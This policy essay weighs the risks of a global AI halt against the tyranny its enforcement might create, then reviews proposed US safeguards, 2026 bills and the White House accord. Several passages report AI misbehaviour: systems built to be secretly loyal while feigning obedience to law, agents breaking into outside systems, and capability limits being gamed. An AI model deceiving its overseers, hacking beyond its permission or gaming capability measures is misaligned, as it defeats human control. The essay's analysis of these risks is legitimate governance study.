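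The danger of enforcing a halt also depends on how much countries want to cheat. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) first, 60 per cent if your rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If your rival is racing, you have reason to race too, but if your rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of your own extinction. Carlsmith uses this example to show that holding back can serve each country's own interest if it expects the other to do the same. Leaders who believed these numbers would need inspectors mostly for reassurance, but the enforcer would have to coerce leaders who thought AI was safe, because they would still want to cheat.

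Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, doubts that inspectors could reassure anyone. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026) argues that nuclear inspections work because inspectors can visit reactors and enrichment plants, while a 70-billion-parameter model training on rented chips looks from outside like a computer running a weather forecast. This is a good point about small models but a weaker one about frontier models, which need enormous data centres and chips from a handful of suppliers. Koonin expects a treaty to restrain honest democracies and leave dictatorships free. If he is right, a worldwide halt would fail before it became a world tyranny, although governments might build a good deal of surveillance while trying to enforce it.

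### The vulnerable world

A vivid picture of this kind of policing comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who is far from hostile to it. In 2019 he compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* explains that white balls are inventions that greatly help people, while a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's example of a black ball was a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

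His "vulnerable world hypothesis" holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. *Civilizational vulnerabilities* describes two features of the default condition: states cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for small groups to commit crimes that almost everyone condemns, and there is no reliable way to govern the world as a whole.

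Bostrom then imagined a remedy in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer. If the computer detects something suspicious, an officer watches the feed and can send a drone or the police. Barnett quotes this passage as a nightmare. But the same paper also contains the best reason for supporters of a halt to accept such a system: if people could make bombs from batteries, the alternative would be ruin. Frontier AI does not fit that example today, since nobody can train a leading model at home. If Hanson is right about costs, the comparison could become closer each year.

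### Whether the enforcer would become a tyrant

In the discussion that followed the 2023 essay, Belrose estimated a roughly 30 to 40 per cent chance of tyranny if the effort to impose a global pause worked. Belrose put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, at only 1 to 2 per cent. Both figures are personal guesses, and Belrose called the tyranny figure a "ballpark".

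A critic replied that it was unclear from the estimate what kind of pause had worked. A new world body with the military power to stop chip production is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors from several countries. Belrose answered that the estimate included some chance of an ordinary treaty, but that a successful pause would very likely need global governance.

The risk of tyranny therefore depends heavily on which arrangement one expects. Suppose a powerful world body has a 45 per cent chance of leading to tyranny and an ordinary treaty has a 5 per cent chance. If a successful pause needs the world body three times out of four, the overall risk is 35 per cent, in the middle of Belrose's range. If an ordinary treaty is enough three times out of four, the risk falls to 15 per cent.

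The world has limited the spread of nuclear weapons for decades through treaties and pressure, without a world government, which supports critics of this argument. Belrose objects that AI will be far more useful than any weapon, so countries will be more tempted to break an agreement. Some proposals are also much milder than a halt. According to *Pause For Thought*, a survey of the 2023 debate, David Manheim suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would approve minor systems quickly and watch frontier models closely.

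A halt might also outlast its purpose. In 2023, Matthew Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He pointed to Germany, which suspended some nuclear power in 2011 for what it said would be three months and then phased it out altogether. An AI halt might be even harder to lift, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe if it could hide its intentions. Officials might also become more reluctant to end the halt the longer it lasted, because they would expect a larger jump in capability when it ended.

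Barnett's other examples are less worrying. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research both ended. The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and many countries' bans on human cloning have lasted for decades without a police state to enforce them. A limit can be permanent without being tyrannical if few people want to break it. The danger of tyranny is greater with AI because so many people would want to break the limit.

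In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal exchange from 2026, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs predicts that politics would make a pause nearly impossible to lift, but also that someone would defect from any limit on training new models within three or four years. A halt that collapsed that soon could still do damage, but it would hardly be a permanent tyranny.

### Tyranny without a halt

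Unrestricted AI could change the present balance of power, which people sometimes overlook when they compare it with a halt. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give reasons to think so in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes AI systems built to be secretly loyal to one person or group. They might pretend to put the law first while covertly advancing the interests of that person or group. Because developers can copy software, a few compromised systems could become an entire disloyal workforce.

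Coups have usually needed many conspirators, and any of them might refuse or talk. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an AI company executive and a few trusted researchers gradually using their unrestricted access to the company's next model to consolidate power. AI could also help rulers already in office. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that governments cannot mistreat their soldiers and police too badly, because they may refuse orders or let others overthrow the government. Automated forces would weaken that restraint, and better surveillance could let a state stop protests before they had any effect.

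Power could also concentrate without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described how most people could lose their influence once AI did all valuable work. They would have no labour to withhold. A government funded by AI would no longer depend on their taxes, much as some oil-rich autocracies do not depend on taxing their citizens. Elections might continue while a small group chose the candidates, shaped the news and decided foreign policy. Hadshar admitted that almost everyone would lose from this and have reason to resist, but thought they might not notice in time, might be busy with other crises, or might accept generous payments instead.

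These scenarios can't give a reliable probability, but they show that the chance of tyranny without a halt is well above zero, and that a halt could raise or lower it. Carlsmith suggests that slower development would give countries time to build checks on AI-powered governments and companies. He also worries that international restraint would push all frontier work into one project or under one dominant country. A domestic regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but there is no neutral party above the great powers to regulate AI in the same way. Hadshar is also wary of merging all AI development into a single international institution.

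### Comparing the two dangers

Suppose human extinction and permanent tyranny are equally bad. Let *R* be the risk of AI disaster that a halt removes, *H* the chance of tyranny under the halt, and *F* the chance of tyranny if AI stays free of restrictions. The halt helps only if

*R* > *H* − *F*.

This is the earlier trade-off between harm averted (*cB*) and expected misuse (*mM*), except that some of the tyranny would have happened anyway. In the table, the 2 per cent comes from Belrose's range for AI risk and the 35 per cent is the middle of Belrose's range for tyranny. The other numbers are invented.

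| Assumptions | *R* | *H* | *F* | Net benefit of halt (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's figures, no tyranny without a halt | 2% | 35% | 0% | −33 |
| Belrose's figures, some tyranny without a halt | 2% | 35% | 20% | −13 |
| The same chances of tyranny, much higher AI risk | 20% | 35% | 20% | +5 |
| Belrose's AI risk, milder enforcement | 2% | 15% | 20% | +7 |

Someone who accepts Belrose's figures should oppose a halt unless unrestricted AI has at least a 33 per cent chance of ending in tyranny. Someone who thinks a halt would remove a 20 per cent risk of extinction may reasonably accept a rather frightening enforcer. If a mild treaty prevented more AI-enabled tyranny than it caused, it could be worthwhile even for people who think misaligned AI is very unlikely.

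The chance that a halt succeeds doesn't affect whether the AI risk it would prevent outweighs the risk of a global enforcer, because a failed halt neither prevents an AI disaster nor creates that enforcer. But a failed attempt could still drive research underground or leave new surveillance in place, and that risk is a reason not to try.

The assumption that tyranny is as bad as extinction can be challenged, because every totalitarian government of the past century that has fallen left survivors who could build something better. If tyranny is only a tenth as bad, the 35 per cent chance of it in the table's first row is equivalent to a 3.5 per cent chance of extinction, which still outweighs the 2 per cent risk that the halt removes. If there is a 20 per cent chance of tyranny even without the halt, the halt adds only 15 percentage points, equivalent to a 1.5 per cent chance of extinction,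 and is slightly the better option.

If the enforcer became a tyranny, how long it lasted may depend on whether it obeyed its own halt. If it did, it would have to govern with existing AI and with human police, who can refuse orders. Even that would be bad, because existing AI can do a lot for a surveillance state. If the enforcer exempted itself for reasons of national security, it could develop stronger AI while forbidding everyone else to, and it might become impossible to remove.

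Barnett agrees that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a global police state. In 2023 he thought the case for expecting such a catastrophe was abstract and lacked firm evidence from real AI systems. There is more evidence now, including the incidents that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded and a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These incidents make a 1 to 2 per cent estimate of the risk of extinction harder to defend, though they fall far short of showing that extinction is likely.

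### The cost of waiting

Even a halt without any tyranny would delay the benefits of AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once gives a longer expected life than never launching when

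(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

The formula leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude from it that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. When he adds that option, the best delay is usually less than ten years. There is no reason to wait long if safety research is either very fast, since the risk soon falls, or very slow, since waiting barely reduces it. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, in part by creating a powerful system of control that makes totalitarianism more likely.

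His calculation counts only people alive today, which he acknowledges is a partial view. Carlsmith thinks leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission, and runs a rougher version that includes them. He puts an average person's risk of death at about 0.75 per cent a year and the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes at 0.1 per cent. Waiting another year is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He expects safety research to achieve that reduction for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

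Both calculations favour a limited delay over an indefinite halt in many cases, and a few years is also about as long as Carlsmith is confident that countries could police chips alone. But Bostrom would often put the delay near the end, moving quickly to AI of roughly human ability and then pausing briefly before full deployment. During that pause, a few developers or governments would hold the world's most powerful system while everyone else waited. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a similar situation as an opening for a coup.

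## Ways to limit the power of a government enforcer

Published criteria, deadlines and appeals can make an enforcer's ordinary favouritism, retaliation and errors easier to detect and undo, but they can't stop a ruler who ignores the courts. Many recent American proposals for such procedures respond to the Commerce Department's shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026. That order mainly restricted access to finished models, but similar procedures could govern an order to stop an experiment or a training run.

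The Atlantic Council published one of the clearest proposals in July. Suppose security researchers report that a widely used model helps attackers break into hospital computers. Under the proposal, the government would respond in these steps:

1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, checks the report against criteria that the government has already published.
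2. If the evidence shows broad, ongoing harm, the government records this in a written finding.
3. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may then restrict the model. It may not act without a written finding from CAISI.
4. The commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress receive the finding within 48 hours.
5. The company can appeal against the order or ask for a narrower one.
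6. The order expires after 30 days unless the government renews it with new evidence.

In June, four members of Congress were still asking for the evidence six days after the order. Under this proposal, their colleagues on the committees would have had it within two days. The order lasted only 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have ended it sooner, but the limit might have weakened the government's bargaining position in the private negotiations.

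The proposal would need changes before it could govern research, because an experiment that nobody has run yet has caused no "ongoing harm". An enforcer of research limits would have to act on a prediction, which makes the other safeguards more important.

### Published criteria

Published criteria mainly prevent favouritism, as they do with export controls. The Atlantic Council wants the criteria to state which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Some technical details could stay secret, but the threshold would be public, unlike the classified one in President Trump's June executive order.

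Good criteria can also leave room for exceptions. Schwab and colleagues explain that European Union law presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the developer rebut this with evidence. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test.

Companies can design products that fall just below a published limit, as Nvidia did with its chips, and limits can quickly become outdated. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the former Trump adviser Dean Ball warns that a safety standard written in June might be irrelevant by September. Public criteria can also be so vague that they hardly constrain anyone.

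### Written findings and appeals

If officials must write down their evidence before acting, they can't easily invent a better reason later. This requirement makes it harder to disguise political misuse as a safety decision and helps companies point out honest errors.

In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. But the law on foreign investment barred the court from reviewing the president's decision itself. A right to see the evidence is much more useful if a judge can also overturn the order.

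Appeals can also come too late. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, told a court that losing access to the models was making its business less viable. A small laboratory that depends on one experiment might close before it wins its case, so a fair system needs fast hearings.

Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, also proposes remedies that become stricter as the danger grows:

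| What the reviewers find | What the government may require |
|---|---|
| A narrow way round the safeguards | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and more logging |
| A high-risk capability whose safeguards users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review by several agencies |

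A scale like this limits the damage from a mistaken or spiteful finding, because officials can't jump from a small flaw to a complete shutdown. They could still exaggerate the flaw, so someone independent has to check how they classified it.

### Orders that expire

Expiry dates keep restrictions from staying in force just because nobody reviews them, and stop officials from using one as leverage over a company indefinitely. They work best when somebody other than the enforcer must approve renewal. The American law that the government had used to collect phone records in bulk was due to expire in 2015, so Congress had to decide whether to renew it. The deadline came after Edward Snowden's leaks, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

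Expiry dates have restrained US presidents much less in the case of national emergencies, which presidents can renew by themselves. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

The Atlantic Council's proposal leaves open who would judge whether the evidence for renewal is new. If BIS did, renewals could become routine. Requiring new evidence could also end a justified order, because a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus is just as dangerous on day 31, even if nobody has learned anything more about it. A better rule would have a judge decide whether the danger still exists.

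### Notice to Congress

Requiring an enforcer to notify the legislature of each restriction prevents it from keeping the restriction secret from everyone who could object. Legislators can question officials, cut budgets and change the law. They may also notice that the enforcer keeps restricting the same company.

Notifying members of Congress achieves little if they can't discuss what they learn. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a secret briefing on a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney to complain that he could not consult his staff or any outside expert, but the programme continued. Congress would also find it hard to cancel an order, because it would normally have to pass a bill and, if the president vetoed it, override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Members of the president's party may be reluctant to try.

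### Separating the testers from the enforcer

An enforcer that runs its own tests can look for results that support a decision it has already made. Having another body run the tests makes this harder. The US National Transportation Safety Board, for example, investigates plane crashes but can't write aviation rules, so it can criticise the regulator without defending its own rules. In 1975 Congress moved the board out of the Transportation Department to make it more independent.

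The Atlantic Council's plan would keep CAISI and BIS in the Commerce Department, where one secretary could pressure both. CAISI is also weak. Ball writes that the administration dismissed its new head within days, and that much of its staff was reportedly under a stop-work order in the weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Rasser puts its staff at about 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, roughly a tenth of what its British counterpart spends.

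Separating information gathering from enforcement can also keep information flowing. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing results with CAISI if those results can lead to punishment, and advises against basing review thresholds on what companies volunteer. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential safety reports since 1976 so that pilots do not have to send them to the regulator. Schwab and colleagues found that India's guidelines similarly keep penalties out of its planned national database of AI incidents.

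But the survey also shows that separation can go too far. Of the 144 governing bodies it lists in the twenty jurisdictions, only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Of 31 bodies created specifically for AI, only four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. None of the safety or evaluation institutes has such powers. That leaves them little power to abuse, but an institute that found a dangerous model would have to persuade another body to act. A better law would require the body with enforcement powers to respond publicly to each finding by a set date.

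### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

Inspectors general are officials inside American agencies who investigate waste and abuse and report to both Congress and the agency's head. They are especially useful where secrecy keeps courts and journalists from seeing the evidence.

In 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported on the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Horowitz found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to a secret court. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had caused the FBI to open the wider investigation, but said the FBI had not satisfactorily explained the errors. An inspector with similar access to documents and witnesses could help distinguish political misuse from honest error in an AI case. But Horowitz's report came more than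 two years after the surveillance ended, and an inspector general can only recommend changes.

Presidents can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general, partly because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

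According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a House draft called the Great American AI Act would forbid AI developers to retaliate against whistleblowers. That would help an enforcer learn about hidden experiments, but preventing abuse by the enforcer requires similar protection for its own staff, such as a tester who reports that a boss ordered a false finding. Federal employees can already appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board over retaliation for whistleblowing, although courts have let the president dismiss that board's members at will.

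### A formal role for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism" as a remedy for regulatory capture. A company and its regulator often do better by cooperating than by fighting over every violation, but the close relationship that makes cooperation possible can also lead to capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public-interest group three rights:

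- to see all the information the regulator has
- to take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company
- to sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator

Under Ayres and Braithwaite's proposal, a public interest group could bring a case itself if the regulator ignored a violation as a favour to a company. They recognised that companies might capture the group too, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place.

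The economist David Weil found in 1991 that American workplaces with unions were more likely to get safety inspections and received closer scrutiny. This suggests that an organised third party can prevent lax enforcement, but it doesn't show that one can restrain an abusive enforcer. A group that wants to stop AI research might welcome a refusal that officials issued out of spite, so researchers would need representatives in the process too.

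Full access to information is also risky when the information could help someone build a weapon. The government could require security clearances, but it might then deny them to its critics. An outside judge could review such denials.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until 2026, the obvious way to protect an AI enforcer from political pressure was to make it an independent agency. Congress would give its leaders fixed terms and let the president dismiss them only for good cause, such as neglect of duty. A leader could then refuse to punish the president's critics without being fired for it. The Supreme Court had upheld this arrangement in *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case about the Federal Trade Commission.

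In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from that commission because her service was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss those who exercise it. The commission makes binding rules, investigates companies and seeks penalties. An agency that licensed AI research would do much the same, so the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders too.

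The majority's argument has some merit. Voters can remove a president but not a powerful commissioner, so an enforcer under the president has a clearer electoral mandate. But that mandate offers little protection to a laboratory the president wants to punish.

The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to leave Lisa Cook on the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her case continued. Trump had tried to dismiss her over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denies. The majority stressed the bank's unusual history and said Cook was entitled to notice and a chance to respond. It did not decide whether the allegation would justify her dismissal. Congress could try to give an AI licensing agency the Federal Reserve's structure, but the attempt would probably fail because a new agency would have no comparable history.

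Rasser's proposal, published three weeks after these rulings, relies partly on fixed, staggered terms for the leaders of a new AI security agency. Because the agency could issue emergency orders, the president could probably dismiss its leaders before their terms end. Some of Rasser's other safeguards don't depend on the leaders' job security, including waiting periods before officials can take industry jobs, funding from Congress instead of company fees, and a date on which the agency closes unless Congress renews it.

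Congress can require any enforcer to publish criteria, issue written findings and meet deadlines, and can make an order invalid if officials skip a step. A president could replace the head of the agency, but the replacement would have to follow the same law. Congress could also require a federal judge, who has life tenure, to approve any order that lasts more than a few weeks.

The testing body might keep more independence than the enforcer. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that the Court left open the status of agencies in the legislative branch. One of these is the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom the president can't dismiss. Congress could create a similar body to test AI models and publish the results. Congress probably could not give that body a veto over the executive's orders,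 because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. A judge could still consider the body's findings.

The ruling doesn't apply to state agencies. They have governors of their own who might misuse them, and Congress could override their rules.

### Limits on sanctions and informal pressure

Nearly all these safeguards apply to formal orders, but an official can often get the same result with a phone call. A White House official told Politico that the administration had resorted to export controls in June only "after begging them for hours to work with us". If a company gives in during such a call, there is no written finding, expiry date or order to appeal.

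An agency can have great influence even without formal enforcement powers. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

The Atlantic Council wants Congress to define what the government may and may not demand of AI developers. Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and threatens free expression. Companies already have some protection, because the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech for them. But a company has to prove the coercion, and it may prefer not to sue if it needs approval for its next model. A public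 log of officials' requests to AI companies would make coercion easier to prove, and secret details could go to a judge or inspector.

Ball would have officials make fewer decisions about individual models. In his essay, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) dates to 26 June, he proposes a national version of the state laws that require companies to publish safety plans. The government would then license private auditors to check whether companies followed their plans, and could reward certified companies with protection from some lawsuits.

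If officials approved auditors instead of models, it would be harder for them to punish a company by blocking a release. They could still pressure an auditor by threatening its licence. Under the Great American AI Act, the director of CAISI would issue those licences, and the Commerce Secretary can dismiss the director.

Ball also wants the rules to cover the whole laboratory, including its internal use of AI for research. This could catch dangers that arise before release but would let outsiders see far more of the laboratory's work. Ball disclosed that he would soon join OpenAI, so he had a personal interest in the result.

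### The enforcers in the 2026 bills

The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create a fairly narrow emergency power. According to Washington Examiner's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a dangerous model or limit how heavily people use it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Roll Call (2026) reports that a company could be penalised up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The department's cybersecurity agency would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. Written rules would help prevent favouritism, but the department that issues the orders would also write the rules.

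The Sanders–Casar bill and Representative Khanna's planned bill would create much stronger enforcers. The details in the table come from Roll Call, Reason and Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*. Stan worked from press reports of a summary of Khanna's bill, so the bill's final text may differ.

| Question | Sanders–Casar | Khanna |
|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it? | A new cabinet department | A new federal agency |
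| What needs approval? | Public release, after companies submit plans for development | Training and release |
| What is banned? | Superintelligence and any system with one of six "precursor" traits | Models that improve themselves or change their own goals or shutdown controls |
| Who provides expertise? | An advisory board | Independent auditors inside each laboratory, who report to the agency |
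| When does it end? | The ban is permanent; the pause on advanced AI lasts until the department has made rules | When safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity |

The Sanders–Casar bill's criteria are unclear. Del Schlangen points out in *Reason* that it defines a precursor trait as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their own description the bill would outlaw existing systems. It would be a crime to develop, possess or fund such a system, whether deliberately or recklessly. If nearly every leading laboratory is breaking the law, prosecutors can choose which one to charge, and political misuse becomes much easier.

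Neither bill's pause has a fixed end date. An administration that wanted to keep the industry under pressure could delay the safety rules, while one that favoured the industry could quickly approve weak ones. A deadline for the rules, with a vote in Congress if officials missed it, would limit both abuses.

Khanna's agency would write the rules, issue the licences, audit the models and regulate the chips. This would avoid confusion between agencies in a crisis, but no separate body would test the evidence for refusing a licence. The auditors might help if they could publish their disagreements with the agency. Khanna consulted several AI safety nonprofits about the bill, which gave groups outside the industry some influence, but consultation during drafting is much weaker than the continuing rights that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

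Both bills would still improve on the June letter in that Congress would have openly authorised the power, and a rejected applicant could normally sue under ordinary administrative law unless the final text prevented it.

Critics object to the bill for different reasons. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects to the prospect of "comprehensive government control", a concern that better safeguards could partly address. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Safeguards can't address that objection, because even a perfectly fair enforcer of a ban would block useful research. The Alliance for Secure AI shares the sponsors' concern about superintelligence but called for a more measured approach. But Cappelletti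 reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the present course will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

Casar suggested in November that Congress might instead pass a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, possibly with some Republican votes. Such a bill would need to define this kind of AI much more clearly than the September bill does. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) expects the threat of a presidential veto to favour lighter rules.

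### The cost in an emergency

The main drawback of these safeguards is that each one can slow the government down in a real emergency. In June officials acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, while Rasser's proposed emergency review would take up to 72 hours. Rasser argues that this is fast enough because reviewers would only check a specific claim against what they already knew about the model from earlier tests. That is plausible for a released model, but reviewers might know nothing about a new experiment inside a laboratory.

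Suppose a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and checking it takes three days. Leaving the model running does $1 billion of damage a day if the warning is right, while shutting it down wastes $50 million a day if the warning is wrong.

| Response | Expected cost over three days |
|---|---|
| Check first, then act | 10% × 3 × $1 billion = $300 million |
| Act first, then check | 90% × 3 × $50 million = $135 million |

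Here the government should act first. If the possible damage were only $200 million a day, checking first would be better, at a cost of $60 million. At these odds, acting first makes sense only if the daily damage would be more than nine times the daily cost of a mistaken shutdown. The case for acting first is stronger when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because no order can retrieve copies people have already downloaded.

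But an official who is free to act first has a reason to call everything an emergency. The law could therefore let a named official sign an immediate order that lasts 72 hours, and require a written finding and a judge's approval to extend it. Criteria would already exist, and notice to Congress could follow the order, so neither would delay it much. They would still take up a small expert staff's time, and fear of a later investigation might make an honest official hesitate. Congress can reduce the delay by paying for more testers and for judges who are available at night, but can't eliminate it.

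## Companies, auditors and international bodies as enforcers

Congress can make a government enforcer publish its reasons and meet deadlines, but the president will usually still choose the people who run it. Some proposals would therefore give part of the enforcement to AI companies, private auditors or an international body. A president with a grudge against a laboratory would then have fewer ways to act on it. But companies might use their enforcement power to hold back competitors, and powerful states might use an international body against weaker ones.

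### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The title uses President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

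1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

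The first layer applies during training, so the accord covers activity inside the laboratory that most American law does not. But it creates no legal duties and no penalty for a company that breaks its promise, though it leaves open the possibility of later laws. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic but called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

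Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to a schedule. By the end of December, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

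The government is involved even when companies police themselves. The companies settled these dates with a White House task force. One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October the task force told laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that displeases the task force has no published standard to cite and no formal order to appeal.

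Companies can also influence the government. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. Brockman signed the accord for OpenAI. This gives outsiders a reason to want evidence beyond the signers' assurances, though it doesn't prove regulatory capture, since Trump opposed new AI rules anyway.

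Internal controls also fail when executives ignore them. According to Basu, the *New York Times* revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee might have overruled the executives, because its members don't run the company. But directors usually answer to investors, who may lose a lot from a delay. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

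### Limits that companies set for each other

Companies can act much faster than states because they know what their unreleased models can do and don't need a law to stop a training run. OpenAI paused some training soon after one of its models reached the internet in September, and Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April. An agreement between laboratories could also cover their offices in every country. Biologists paused some experiments before the Asilomar conference without any threat of punishment, though they had less to lose than AI companies do.

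On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that frontier laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people themselves became more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

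The laboratories would need a common measure of capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Suppose a text has *N* words, and *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next. Then

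perplexity = (1 / (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>))<sup>1/N</sup>.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. If it gives every correct word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2. More capable models generally score lower, so laboratories could agree not to build models that score below a certain level.

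Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to lead laboratories to use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. A laboratory could stop improving its model's text prediction just short of the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make it much better at breaking into computers.

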